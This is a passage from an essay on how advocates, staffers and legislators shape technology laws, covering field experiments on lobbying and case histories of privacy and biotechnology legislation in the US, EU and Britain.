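| South, 2016: citizen advocate | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| South, 2016: legislative staffer | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
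| North, 2016: college lobbyist | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| North, 2017: college lobbyist | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| North, 2018: association president | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the three lobbyists increased support. The estimates for the advocate and the college lobbyist make a gain of more than about three points unlikely. But so few members tweeted that even a two-point gain would have been a large proportional increase. The college lobbyist also asked the control group to tweet, so the 2016 and 2017 results from the North show only that adding a research sheet to the request did not increase support.

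For the staffer, the raw difference was 10.4 points but the adjusted one was only 4.0, because bills differ in popularity far more than members differ in how they treat a typical bill, and by chance a disproportionate number of the staffer's briefings were on two popular bills. Suppose 10% of members cosponsor each of 14 ordinary bills and 60% cosponsor each of two popular ones. If every bill comes up equally often, average support is about 16%. If the popular bills make up a quarter of the staffer's briefings instead of an eighth, support among briefed members will be 22.5% even if the briefings have no effect. The adjustment removes this error by comparing members who were briefed on a bill with members who weren't briefed on the same bill.

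The adjusted effect has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the data fit anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10, and this experiment alone does not establish that the staffer had any effect. Camp and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates. The adjusted gap between the two messengers was 5.2 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.7 if the estimates are treated as independent, so chance could easily have produced it. Zelizer's earlier and more precise result for the staffer strengthens their case. The advocate did 6.2 points worse than that, more than twice the standard error, though the comparison is across different years and bills.

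Even if the gap is real, it may not apply to staffers and lobbyists in general, because only one person played each role and one may have been more persuasive. Still, it makes sense that members would trust someone who works for their own bipartisan caucus and wants nothing from them. AI safety groups that brief legislators are more like the lobbyist than the staffer, however good their information is.

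Members of the public also respond to a messenger's apparent interests. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes an online experiment by Adam Berinsky with about 1,600 people on the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels". Support for the reform was 51% among people who had not read the rumour and 42% among those who had. It was 48% when a prominent Republican corrected the rumour, but 37% when a prominent Democrat did. If legislators react similarly, an engineer from a company that a new law would regulate may be a better witness for it than a campaigner.

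### Colleagues

Legislators also learn about bills from one another, but they choose whom to talk to, so friends may vote alike because they already agreed. Zelizer got around this problem by studying legislators who shared offices. If a randomly assigned briefing makes one member more likely to cosponsor a bill, and an officemate who wasn't briefed on it also becomes more likely to cosponsor, the officemate was probably following the member.

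Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) reports that in two experiments, briefing a legislator had an effect on officemates nearly 80% as large as the direct effect. If a briefing adds 5 percentage points to one member's chance of cosponsoring and 4 points to an officemate's, then 100 briefings gain nine cosponsors instead of five. The effect on officemates appeared for bills that reached the floor but not for bills that failed in committee, which suggests that members look to colleagues mainly when they have to vote. A well-liked sponsor may therefore gain votes on the floor without being any more likely to get a hearing.

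The 80% figure is less certain than it looks. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials* give separate results for the second experiment, which seems to be the one in which Camp and colleagues compared the staffer with the advocate. The staffer's briefings had an adjusted effect of 4.4 points on the member and 6.4 on the officemate, compared with 0.7 and 4.4 for the advocate's. These differences are probably noise, since the standard errors are 3 points or more and it would be odd if advocacy that didn't move a member still persuaded the officemate.

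A third experiment in Zelizer's dissertation randomised bills instead of members. The Bipartisan Freshman Caucus, a group of first-term legislators, drew bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Cosponsorship and votes in favour both increased for the bills it discussed, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Before any discussion, members were less willing to support a bill from the other party than one from their own, even when the two sponsors' general views were equally close to theirs. Discussion nearly eliminated this penalty. For a technology on which the parties have not yet taken sides, an early discussion among new legislators from both parties seems easy to try. But the experiment had fewer units to compare than the briefings did, because it assigned whole bills, and votes in favour were already so common that they could not rise much.

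Laws also spread between states, and legislators may follow colleagues elsewhere whom they rarely see. *Legislative support for environmental policy innovation* (2024) tests this with members who had signed joint letters through the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators. In their *Registered Report*, Gopal and Desmarais describe their plan to map the network from 15 letters and 761 signers. Two legislators count as connected if they signed the same letters significantly more often than expected from their individual signing habits. The researchers then look for an environmental bill that a legislator's contact in another state has backed and that has no equivalent in the legislator's own state. They email the legislator a summary and ask for an opinion, randomly varying how much they reveal about other network members' support.

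This experiment comes unusually close to testing how a first law inspires others, because the policy is new to the legislator's state. However, it measures only whether the legislator's emailed reply is favourable, and a legislator can send a favourable reply quickly without giving the bill any further thought. Most of the signers are Democrats who have already endorsed environmental causes, so the network also leaves out most of the people who would need persuading.

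### Constituents and dinner companions

Legislators seem to respond to calls from voters but not to calls from lobbyists. In Michigan, Bergan and Rick Cole randomly assigned legislators to receive calls from constituents in favour of a bill (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). Legislators who got at least one call were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was. Camp and colleagues report that in Alan Yan's 2020 experiment, which compared messengers more directly, a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

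Calls may work because they tell legislators something about their districts. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and sent district results to a random half of the legislature. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote with local opinion. But in another field experiment, Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found that most state legislators did not care about learning what the public thought. And when few voters have heard of a risk, they may have no settled opinion for a poll to measure, and an organiser has to find the callers first.

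Lobbyists may be more persuasive outside the office. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group to meet at the Capitol and another to meet at a restaurant, and did not contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy on social media. Office meetings made little difference, much as in Camp and colleagues' experiments, but restaurant meetings increased support.

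It is less clear by how much. In Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, the researchers put the increase at more than 25 points, while Camp and colleagues cite the same experiment for an increase of 12. The smaller figure may cover every office that the firm tried to meet at a restaurant, and the larger one only those that went. The two are related by a simple formula:

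**Effect on offices that went = effect on all offices invited ÷ share that went**

If that is the explanation, a little under half of the offices went (12 ÷ 25). The restaurant also had the most effect on legislators whose earlier positions were close to the group's. This fits the theory that lobbying mainly helps legislators who already agree. Zelizer found the same for briefings.

It is hard to believe all these effects at once. Camp and colleagues mention what statisticians call the piranha problem, which is that if many separate influences each had a large and reliable effect on the same behaviour, they would interfere with one another. A legislator cannot be strongly swayed by every phone call, dinner and briefing in a session. Some of the larger results are therefore probably flukes, or hold only for legislators who had no strong view and heard from nobody else.

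### From support to a new bill

A trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration came closer to measuring new legislation. The programme asks offices in the US Congress what they are already working on and introduces them to researchers who study that subject. According to Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), legislators randomly assigned to receive this help introduced 23% more bills that referred to research evidence. Inverse's *For the people* quotes the underlying paper as saying that the programme "did not seek to increase the number of new bills". The programme started from legislators' existing priorities, such as the opioid crisis, so it could change what their bills contained without putting anything new on the agenda. A reference to research is also easy to add and does not show that the research affected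 the rest of the bill.

In the experiments on public support, somebody had already written the bill or budget item and found a legislator to carry it. There was also little conflict. Zelizer deliberately chose subjects with broad support in both parties, and only one of the 16 veterans' bills in the first experiment received any votes against it. The bills had costs, and business groups opposed one in the 2016 experiment that encouraged paid time off on Veterans Day. But no industry was fighting for its survival, and no party leader had told members how to vote. A briefing that raised the chance of cosponsorship by 5 percentage points under these conditions might have no effect when party leaders have told members how to vote.

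The experiments in the North also left out some of the most influential legislators. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting party leaders regardless, so they could not be randomly assigned. The 2018 experiment excluded holders of key committee posts too, even though a chair's decision to schedule a hearing can help a bill more than dozens of cosponsors. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence on these legislators, or earlier, while someone is still drafting the bill.

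None of these experiments tested whether an advocate can persuade a legislator to introduce a contested technology bill, which is what an advocate with a new risk and a finished draft needs to do. This is partly because a fair test would have to be very large. Suppose 1% of legislators would introduce such a bill anyway and an approach from an advocate doubles this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 legislators in each group. The United States has enough legislators, but their decisions are not independent. Once one member has filed the bill, colleagues in the same chamber have less reason to file their own and more reason to cosponsor.

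Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole states, approaching legislators in 25 and nobody in the other 25. If a fifth of the states would see a bill anyway, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect large enough to raise that share to nearly three fifths. An advocacy group already planning a campaign could run a more modest test. It could list suitable legislators to introduce the bill in every state and randomly choose whether a constituent or an engineer approaches each one first. The group would then learn as much from refusals as from acceptances, but it still would not know which of the bills another legislator would have introduced without being asked.

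## Privacy: a ballot threat, a European rapporteur and an early state law

The evidence on contested technology bills has to come from case histories. Privacy is a good first subject because similar proposals failed in some years and places and passed in others.

### California's ballot threat

In 2017 the California assemblyman Ed Chau carried AB 375, a bill to limit what internet providers could do with their customers' data. Legislators let it stall under pressure from technology companies, according to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?* In June 2018 both houses unanimously passed a much broader AB 375, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Chau carried both versions, so his skill is unlikely to explain why only the second passed.

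Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a ballot initiative, which lets Californians put a proposed law directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. He had become interested in privacy after an engineer said that Americans would "freak out" if they knew how much information Google held on them. *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart* (2019) describes 18 months of research that began in January 2016, followed by two filings in autumn 2017. The campaign needed 366,000 signatures and collected 629,000 between January and May 2018. CalMatters puts Mactaggart's spending at $3.2 million, or about $5 a signature.

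CalMatters says technology companies put up $1 million against the initiative before deciding not to campaign publicly against privacy. Jefferson Public Radio (2018) reported that the technology industry and business groups together had matched Mactaggart's first $2 million. The two figures may count different donors.

State senator Bob Hertzberg objected mainly to a clause that would have required a 70% vote of the legislature to amend the initiative if it became law. In the 40-seat state senate, 13 members could then have blocked any change. Hertzberg offered to work with Mactaggart on a bill if Mactaggart would withdraw the initiative once the bill passed, according to Packet Storm's *The Fight Over The Fight For Californias Privacy Future*. They negotiated for months, and the Associated Press (2018) reported the deal on 21 June. The initiative became eligible for the ballot on 25 June,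 and the California Secretary of State (2018) gave 28 June as the last day to withdraw it. The legislature passed the bill a few hours before that deadline, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day.

An initiative changes what happens if the legislature does nothing. Suppose a senator who sides with the technology companies values having no privacy law at 0, the compromise bill at −4 and the initiative at −10. Without an initiative, the senator votes against the bill, because −4 is worse than 0. If voters have a 60% chance of approving the initiative, rejecting the bill is worth −6 (60% of −10), so the senator votes for it, even though the senator's views and the bill's author are the same as before. In this example, any initiative with more than a 40% chance of passing would change the senator's vote.

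In exchange, the industry won limits on lawsuits. The initiative would have let people sue over violations in general, but the final law let them sue only over certain data breaches and left other violations to the attorney general. Legislators could also amend the law by a simple majority, and they began doing so that summer. Mactaggart accepted the narrower right to sue because a guaranteed law seemed better than risking an election, and because the legislature had added consumer rights that the initiative lacked. Packet Storm attributes "enormous loopholes" in the law to rushed drafting.

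Mactaggart used the same method again. Covington's *New California Ballot Initiative Seeks to Redo CCPA* (2019) describes a second initiative, announced before the first law took effect, that would create a state privacy agency to write rules and audit businesses. Voters approved it as Proposition 24 in November 2020, with about 56% of the vote.

*Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature?* (2018), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asserts that the 2018 law would never have passed without Mactaggart and two friends, Mary Stone Ross and Rick Arney. "Never" is probably too strong, since European rules took effect in May 2018 and many other states have since passed privacy laws. California would likely have passed some privacy law within a few years. But the failure of Chau's narrower bill is good evidence that the state would not have passed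 this law in 2018 without the three of them.

The main rival explanation is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The scandal broke in March 2018, six months after Mactaggart filed the first version of the initiative, so it can't explain the draft, but it may well explain why companies did not want to fight the initiative in public. The text of the law is also evidence of Mactaggart's influence, because it kept the initiative's rights to find out what data a company has collected and to stop the company from selling it.

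Chau and Hertzberg were easier to replace than Mactaggart. Every legislator who disliked the 70% rule had the same reason to make a deal, and in his testimony Mactaggart gave much of the credit to the chair of the senate's judiciary committee and the leaders of both houses. Few people could have replaced Mactaggart, who had money and patience, and had no business before the legislature that the industry could threaten. However, only about half of US states allow ballot initiatives, and there is no federal equivalent.

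### What a rapporteur can do

Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, could neither threaten a ballot measure nor introduce a bill. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose EU legislation. In January 2012 Viviane Reding, the commissioner for justice, proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace a 1995 directive. Each member state had written the directive into its own law, which produced what Greens/EFA's *EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2015) calls "a privacy patchwork". A regulation applies directly in every member state.

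Albrecht became the rapporteur, the member who steers a proposal through the European Parliament. A rapporteur writes the lead committee's draft report, negotiates with the members appointed by other party groups to follow the proposal, and drafts compromises for the committee to vote on. Once the Parliament has a position, the rapporteur negotiates for it with the Council, which represents the national governments. The rapporteur has only one vote, and Albrecht's group held fewer than a tenth of the seats.

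A rapporteur's first draft sets the terms of the argument. Albrecht's draft, published on 8 January 2013, proposed 350 amendments. Van Quathem (2013), a lawyer, warned that anyone hoping for a conciliatory report would be disappointed, since many of the amendments strengthened individuals' rights and regulators' powers. Kuschewsky (2013) reports in *Albrecht Report on the Proposed EU Data Protection Regulation Revisited* that Reding and the French data protection authority welcomed the report, and that industry strongly criticised it.

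Other members responded with so many amendments that the committee postponed its vote. The committee received 3,133, according to Agence Europe's *Vote postponed after 3133 personal data amendments introduced* (2013), and the total for the whole Parliament reached 3,998. Some came from outside groups, much as model bills do in American states. Iptegrity's *EU data privacy law gets a whopping 3133 amendments* mentions a website that listed campaigners' amendments beside the names of the members who had submitted them.

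Discussing 3,133 amendments for five minutes each would take nearly 33 eight-hour days. A committee can't work through them one at a time, so the rapporteur and the other groups' negotiators merge them into compromises, and an adopted compromise displaces the amendments it covers. A large number of amendments therefore increases the influence of whoever drafts the compromises. Albrecht's report went to the full Parliament in March 2014 with 207 amendments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). That is about one for every fifteen submitted in committee.

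In June 2013, after the committee's vote had been postponed, Edward Snowden disclosed that US intelligence agencies were collecting data from large American technology companies. The committee approved the regulation in October by 49 votes to 1, and the full Parliament later approved it by 621 to 10. Snowden's disclosures probably help explain the size of these majorities, because they made opposition to the regulation harder to defend. They can't explain Reding's proposal, which came 17 months earlier, or Albrecht's draft.

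The same committee handled a companion directive on data held by police and courts, with a different rapporteur, Dimitrios Droutsas. He left the Parliament in 2014 and another member took over, yet the directive still passed with the GDPR in April 2016. Being in the same package may have helped it, but its history suggests that the GDPR would also have passed under someone else. Reding and the Commission have a better claim to having put the issue on the agenda, though even they were replacing a 17-year-old law when the internet had obviously changed.

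Albrecht more plausibly influenced the regulation's content. The Commission had proposed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. After Snowden's disclosures, the Parliament asked for 5%, and the final figure was 4%. The increase alone doesn't separate Albrecht's effect from Snowden's. The January draft is better evidence because it moved the text towards stronger rights before the disclosures. A rapporteur from a more business-friendly group could have moved it the other way.

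### An Illinois law that few noticed

In 2008 Pay By Touch was letting shoppers in Illinois pay for groceries with a fingerprint. The company went bankrupt, and court filings revealed that it planned to sell its fingerprint database. The Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) responded by sponsoring a bill, according to Claims Journal's *One State Stands Out in Restricting Corporate Use of Biometrics* (2021). The resulting Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans, voiceprints and similar data.

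State senator Terry Link filed the bill on 14 February 2008, and Representative Kathleen Ryg carried it in the House. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2400* (2008) records votes of 58–0 in the Senate and 113–0 in the House, then 42–0 when the Senate accepted the House's changes. The governor signed it on 3 October.

The Illinois House took up the bill one evening in late May, in a run of bills that all passed 113–0. The clerk introduced it as "a Bill for an Act concerning health" (Illinois House of Representatives, *Transcription Debate*, 2008). Ryg described the bankruptcy, said "I know of no opposition" and offered to answer questions, but nobody asked any.

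The bill had no opponents partly because its supporters had exempted the organisations likely to object. The first version covered public agencies as well as companies, but House amendments exempted the agencies, along with government contractors and banks covered by federal privacy law. The companies that would later pay the most had little reason to lobby because they were not yet collecting this kind of data. Facebook, for example, did not introduce face recognition for photographs until 2010. In Wilson's terms, the costs would fall on a few firms, but those firms had not organised because they did not yet know this.

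The bill as introduced gave "any person aggrieved by a violation" a right to sue. That right survived every amendment, but even the law's critics at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce say in *A Bad Match* (2021) that people filed hardly any suits until 2016. The turning point came in 2019, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in a case about an amusement park that had taken a boy's thumbprint for a season pass. A lower court had held that the boy was not "aggrieved" without some further injury, but the Supreme Court held that the violation itself was enough, as Hartzog explains in *BIPA*. The ACLU and the legislators can take credit for the right to sue, but its force depended on how the courts read "aggrieved."

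Facebook settled a case over its face recognition for $650 million in 2020. That May, Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition service from billions of images taken from the web, said it was cancelling all its private customers' accounts to avoid an injunction in Illinois. People filed more than 2,000 suits between 2018 and 2024, according to Biometric Update's *BIPA one step closer to seeing its first major change*.

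Texas and Washington also passed biometric laws but left enforcement to the state attorney general. Hartzog argues that only private lawsuits seem able to deter companies, because attorneys general have limited resources and are open to political pressure. That argument has weakened since the Texas attorney general obtained $1.4 billion from Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2024, although it took the state 15 years to do so.

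Businesses have tried to undo the Illinois law. In 2021 a bill from the Chicago chamber of commerce to abolish the right to sue failed for lack of support. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, an employer that unlawfully scanned a worker's finger twice a day for 250 days could owe that worker $2.5 million. The legislature changed the rule in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count once, which reduces the maximum in this example to $5,000. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to pending cases, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds that BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

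Even with that limit, the law is formidable. Young (2026) reports in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* that the same court let a class action over the iPhone's photo software proceed. Holland (2026) reports in *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* that in October a judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial.

Without the ACLU, the Illinois legislature would probably not have acted in 2008, because there was no rival bill and no other state had regulated biometrics specifically. The bankruptcy explains the timing. Link mattered less, since a Republican senator joined as chief co-sponsor the day after the bill was filed and any of several others could have sponsored it. A delay of a few years would have made the bill harder to pass, because one with the same right to sue would by then have met organised opposition.

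### The version that spread

Other states tried to copy the Illinois law and mostly failed. *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger, 2023), a paper from a technology industry group, lists seven legislatures that were considering similar bills in January 2023, when Illinois was still the only state whose biometric law let individuals sue. By then opponents could point to the lawsuits in Illinois. In April 2024 a life insurers' association gave Vermont's legislators a U.S. Chamber of Commerce paper on those suits as a warning about the state's privacy bill. The legislature still passed a bill with a limited right to sue, but the governor vetoed it.

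General consumer privacy laws spread much faster, in a form that businesses could accept. Virginia passed the first of these in 2021. Its author, state senator David Marsden, had received a draft from an Amazon lobbyist. Much like California's law, it lets people see and delete their data and opt out of its sale. But it gives them no right to sue and creates no dedicated agency, so only the attorney general can enforce it. Most later state laws follow this pattern. Twenty-two states had privacy laws by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

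Mactaggart therefore probably influenced these states in two ways. California's law gave them the basic idea of letting people opt out, which Mactaggart preferred to Europe's reliance on consent because most people simply click "I agree". The law also gave companies a reason to support moderate laws in other states before someone proposed strict ones. Counting the states that have acted would overstate how far Mactaggart's policy spread, since the stronger enforcement mostly stayed in California.

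### Why Congress has no general privacy law

Members of Congress from both parties say they want a national privacy law, but they disagree about whether it should override stronger state laws (preemption) and whether individuals should be able to sue. The Record's *Why an Illinois law is at the center of Congress' debate* describes how advocacy groups and Democrats cited the Illinois law as proof that the right to sue works, while business groups cited lawsuits under it as the reason to leave that right out of a national law.

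| Federal bill | State laws | Individual right to sue | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Overrides most, but spares the Illinois biometric law | Limited and delayed | Passed a House committee 53–2, no floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Overrides most | Yes, with limits | Committee vote cancelled |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Overrides all on the same matters | None | House subcommittee hearing in June |

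The 2022 bill came closest. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, declined to schedule a vote on it, objecting that it did not match California's protections. Mactaggart's success in California may therefore have helped prevent a federal law. The bill would probably have failed anyway, because Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the responsible Senate committee, also opposed it. Cantwell then co-wrote the 2024 bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. House Republican leaders objected, and McMorris Rodgers cancelled the vote.

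Representative John Joyce's 2026 bill is closer to the Virginia model. The head of Kentucky's chamber of commerce told the June hearing that "the model is proven", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Democrats objected that the bill would stop Californians from deleting their data from all data brokers in one step. Hawaii's consumer protection office also opposes it, arguing that a federal ceiling would limit the state's ability to respond to new technologies, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

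Each new state law makes this disagreement harder to settle. Companies that must follow 22 sets of rules want a single national one more than they did when only California had a law. But members of Congress from states with strong laws now have protections to lose, and the officials who enforce those laws now lobby to keep them.

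## Biotechnology: recombinant DNA, embryos and genetic discrimination

Preemption, one of the two questions that have stalled a national privacy law, also helped defeat the first federal bills on genetic engineering. The bills covered recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genes from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy them. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to stop certain experiments because an altered bacterium might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures matched to its risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, built on this agreement in guidelines issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines bound the researchers it funded but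 not private companies.

### A mayor and a citizens' board

On the same day, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the subject at city hall. According to *From Controversy to Cure*, Vellucci, who often fought with Harvard, was outraged to learn from a newspaper article that the university planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research. In the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium, but the council agreed to three months, which it later extended, and appointed nine residents to a review board.

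The board heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In February 1977 the council turned almost all of the board's recommendations into an ordinance, which required laboratories to train their staff and submit a manual of safety procedures to a new city committee. Vellucci proposed an amendment to ban the research completely, but it failed, Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Vellucci then voted for the ordinance.

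Vellucci therefore had little effect on the ordinance's contents, which came from the NIH and the nine residents. The newspaper article explains the timing. Others were also pressing the issue, including the Boston chapter of Science for the People, a group of activist scientists that set out its case in its *Current Opinion* (1976). But Vellucci, as mayor, could call a council hearing, which activists could not do, so he probably did get the risk onto the city's agenda that summer. This fits Cairney's view that one person can do more in a city than in Congress.

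Cambridge Day credits the 1976 debate with leading to the later biotechnology boom around Kendall Square. Clear local rules may have reassured companies, but being near Harvard and MIT was also an obvious reason to settle there.

### Kennedy's bills

Senator Edward Kennedy had far more power than a mayor. In 1977 he chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, and his party held both chambers of Congress and the presidency. Most scientists and the Carter administration accepted that the NIH guidelines should also apply to private companies, and a bill that did only that might well have passed.

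Kennedy's bill went further by proposing a national commission of 11 members, six of whom had to be non-biologists, and local committees to approve research proposals. A third of each local committee would be non-biologists with no connection to the institution. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, objected that this would "delegate too much authority to lay people".

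Scientists also wanted a federal law to stop other cities from doing what Cambridge had done. An administration committee had recommended that federal law preempt local rules, but Kennedy's bill removed most of that preemption. Stanford geneticists complained in a letter to Kennedy that every locality could now reopen the debate about what counted as safe (Stanford University School of Medicine, 1977). Harvard lobbied hard for preemption too. The Harvard Crimson reported that by 1978 both sides agreed that the main House bill closely resembled one Harvard's lobbyists had drafted, while Kennedy was expected to leave preemption out of his next bill.

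Meanwhile, the risk had begun to look smaller. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had helped write the guidelines, sent the NIH a long letter in April 1977 with evidence for relaxing them. In June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine hostile to regulation from the start. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that some of the scientists who had first warned about the research were now lobbying against strict controls on it. In September, Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, citing new work by the Stanford biologist Stanley Cohen that suggested bacteria could recombine genes in this way without human help. None of the 1978 bills reached a floor vote in either chamber.

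The lobbying is hard to separate from the evidence because the same people supplied both. Scientists who wanted to continue their research had an interest in finding it safe. But the NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines in the following years and no epidemic occurred, so the new assessments appear to have been right.

The guidelines also made it easy for Congress to do nothing. California's technology companies accepted a privacy law in 2018 to avoid a ballot initiative they considered worse. Scientists in 1977 had no similar reason to accept a law, because without one they would keep following rules that they had largely written.

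Kennedy was not essential to getting the subject considered, since the administration had its own proposal and Representative Paul Rogers carried a bill in the House. Scientists fought hardest against the parts of the Senate bill that were most clearly Kennedy's, the lay majority on the commission and the weak preemption. Kennedy may therefore have made a federal law less likely. The delay mattered because the case for any law was weakening each month.

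### Slaughter's thirteen years

Louise Slaughter, a Democratic representative from New York and a trained microbiologist, took much longer than Kennedy but succeeded. In December 1995 she introduced a bill to stop health insurers from discriminating based on genetic information, for example by refusing to cover a woman who carried a gene linked to breast cancer. Later versions also covered employers. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act became law in May 2008.

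| Congress | House majority | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Republican | No vote on Slaughter's bill, but a wider health insurance law gives partial protection |
| 2003–04 | Republican | Senate passes a bill 95–0, House does not vote |
| 2005–06 | Republican | Senate passes a bill 98–0, House does not hold a hearing |
| 2007–08 | Democratic | House passes the bill 420–3, Senate passes it 95–0 after a year's delay |

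The 1996 law left large gaps. Insurers could still require applicants to take genetic tests and charge more because of the results, according to The Nation's *Banning Genetic Discrimination*. Slaughter kept reintroducing the bill and assigned staff to it. A former aide who joined her office in 2003 told Galloway, in an interview for the American Society of Human Genetics, that the bill was the main reason for the job. The aide's work included drafting talking points and letters to other members of Congress.

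American Medical News (2005) reported that by 2005 the bill had 120 House cosponsors, the support of President Bush and a Republican lead sponsor, Judy Biggert of Illinois, but could not get a hearing. Employers' groups opposed it. The House later passed the bill 420–3, which suggests that the obstacle was the committee chairs and party leaders who controlled the schedule rather than a lack of votes.

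After the Democrats won the House in the 2006 election, Slaughter became chair of the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the floor. The House passed the bill within four months. In the Senate, Tom Coburn, the Oklahoma Republican whose influence the effectiveness scores don't measure, then blocked it for a year because he feared it would expose businesses to lawsuits. He used a hold, a notice that a senator will object to bringing up a bill without full debate. McCook reported that he agreed to lift the hold in April 2008, after negotiators clarified the limits on employers' liability.

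The election therefore explains the timing better than Slaughter's persistence does. A scandal in 2001 had not moved the House to act, and it did nothing for six years after a federal agency sued a railway company for secretly testing injured workers' blood for a genetic trait. By the time of the election, the bill did not depend on Slaughter, because the Republican senator Olympia Snowe had carried a Senate version for years, Biggert could have led in the House, and most states had passed their own laws. Slaughter's strongest claim to influence concerns the 1990s, when few members of Congress were thinking about genetic testing. Slaughter (2013), in *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act*, recalls that genomics was still very young when the first bill appeared, though she was not a neutral witness. Keeping the bill alive also gave its supporters a tested draft and a bipartisan coalition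 when the House changed party control.

How each problem changed over time mattered more than the fact that Slaughter persisted and Kennedy gave up. Kennedy was also one of the main Senate supporters of the genetic discrimination bill, so the same legislator failed with one biotechnology bill and succeeded with another. The case for controlling recombinant DNA weakened with every year that passed without an accident, while every new genetic test gave more people a reason to fear discrimination. Kennedy would probably have achieved nothing by reintroducing his recombinant DNA bill until 1990. People who persisted for thirteen years with a bill like that are also much less likely to appear in a published case study.

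### Embryo research in Britain

Britain's first "test-tube baby" was born in 1978. Scientists could then study human embryos outside the body, and no law restricted this research. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on the subject. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new public authority. At about that point an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, and can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit that anyone could check by counting days. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all embryo research.

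Enoch Powell, by then an Ulster Unionist MP, tried to ban the research before the government responded. He won a place in the private members' ballot and used it to introduce a bill that would have allowed doctors to create an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child, and only with a minister's permission. MPs approved it in principle by 238 votes to 66 in February 1985. Opponents then used up the time for its remaining stages. On one Friday in June, the Labour MP Dennis Skinner did this by starting a debate on when to hold a by-election in Wales. The government gave the bill no extra time, and it did not become law.

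Powell's majority was weaker than it looked, because fewer than half of the 650 MPs had voted. When the House of Commons settled the question in a free vote in April 1990, 364 MPs voted to allow research and 193 to ban it. Since 1985, support for a ban had fallen by 45 votes, while opposition had risen by almost 300. Some of the new votes against a ban came from MPs first elected in 1987. Others probably came from MPs who had missed the 1985 vote, which was held on a Friday, and from MPs whom researchers had since persuaded.

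Powell put embryo research on Parliament's agenda, but the threat of a ban also led researchers to organise, and the people it mobilised defeated the next proposed ban. Scientists, doctors and patients founded a campaign called Progress in 1985, and medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing system that followed Warnock's rules. Days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease, which gave MPs a concrete benefit to weigh against the moral objections. Powell's bill might have passed in 1985 if a few more hours of Friday debating time had allowed a final vote, and British policy might then have been different for decades.

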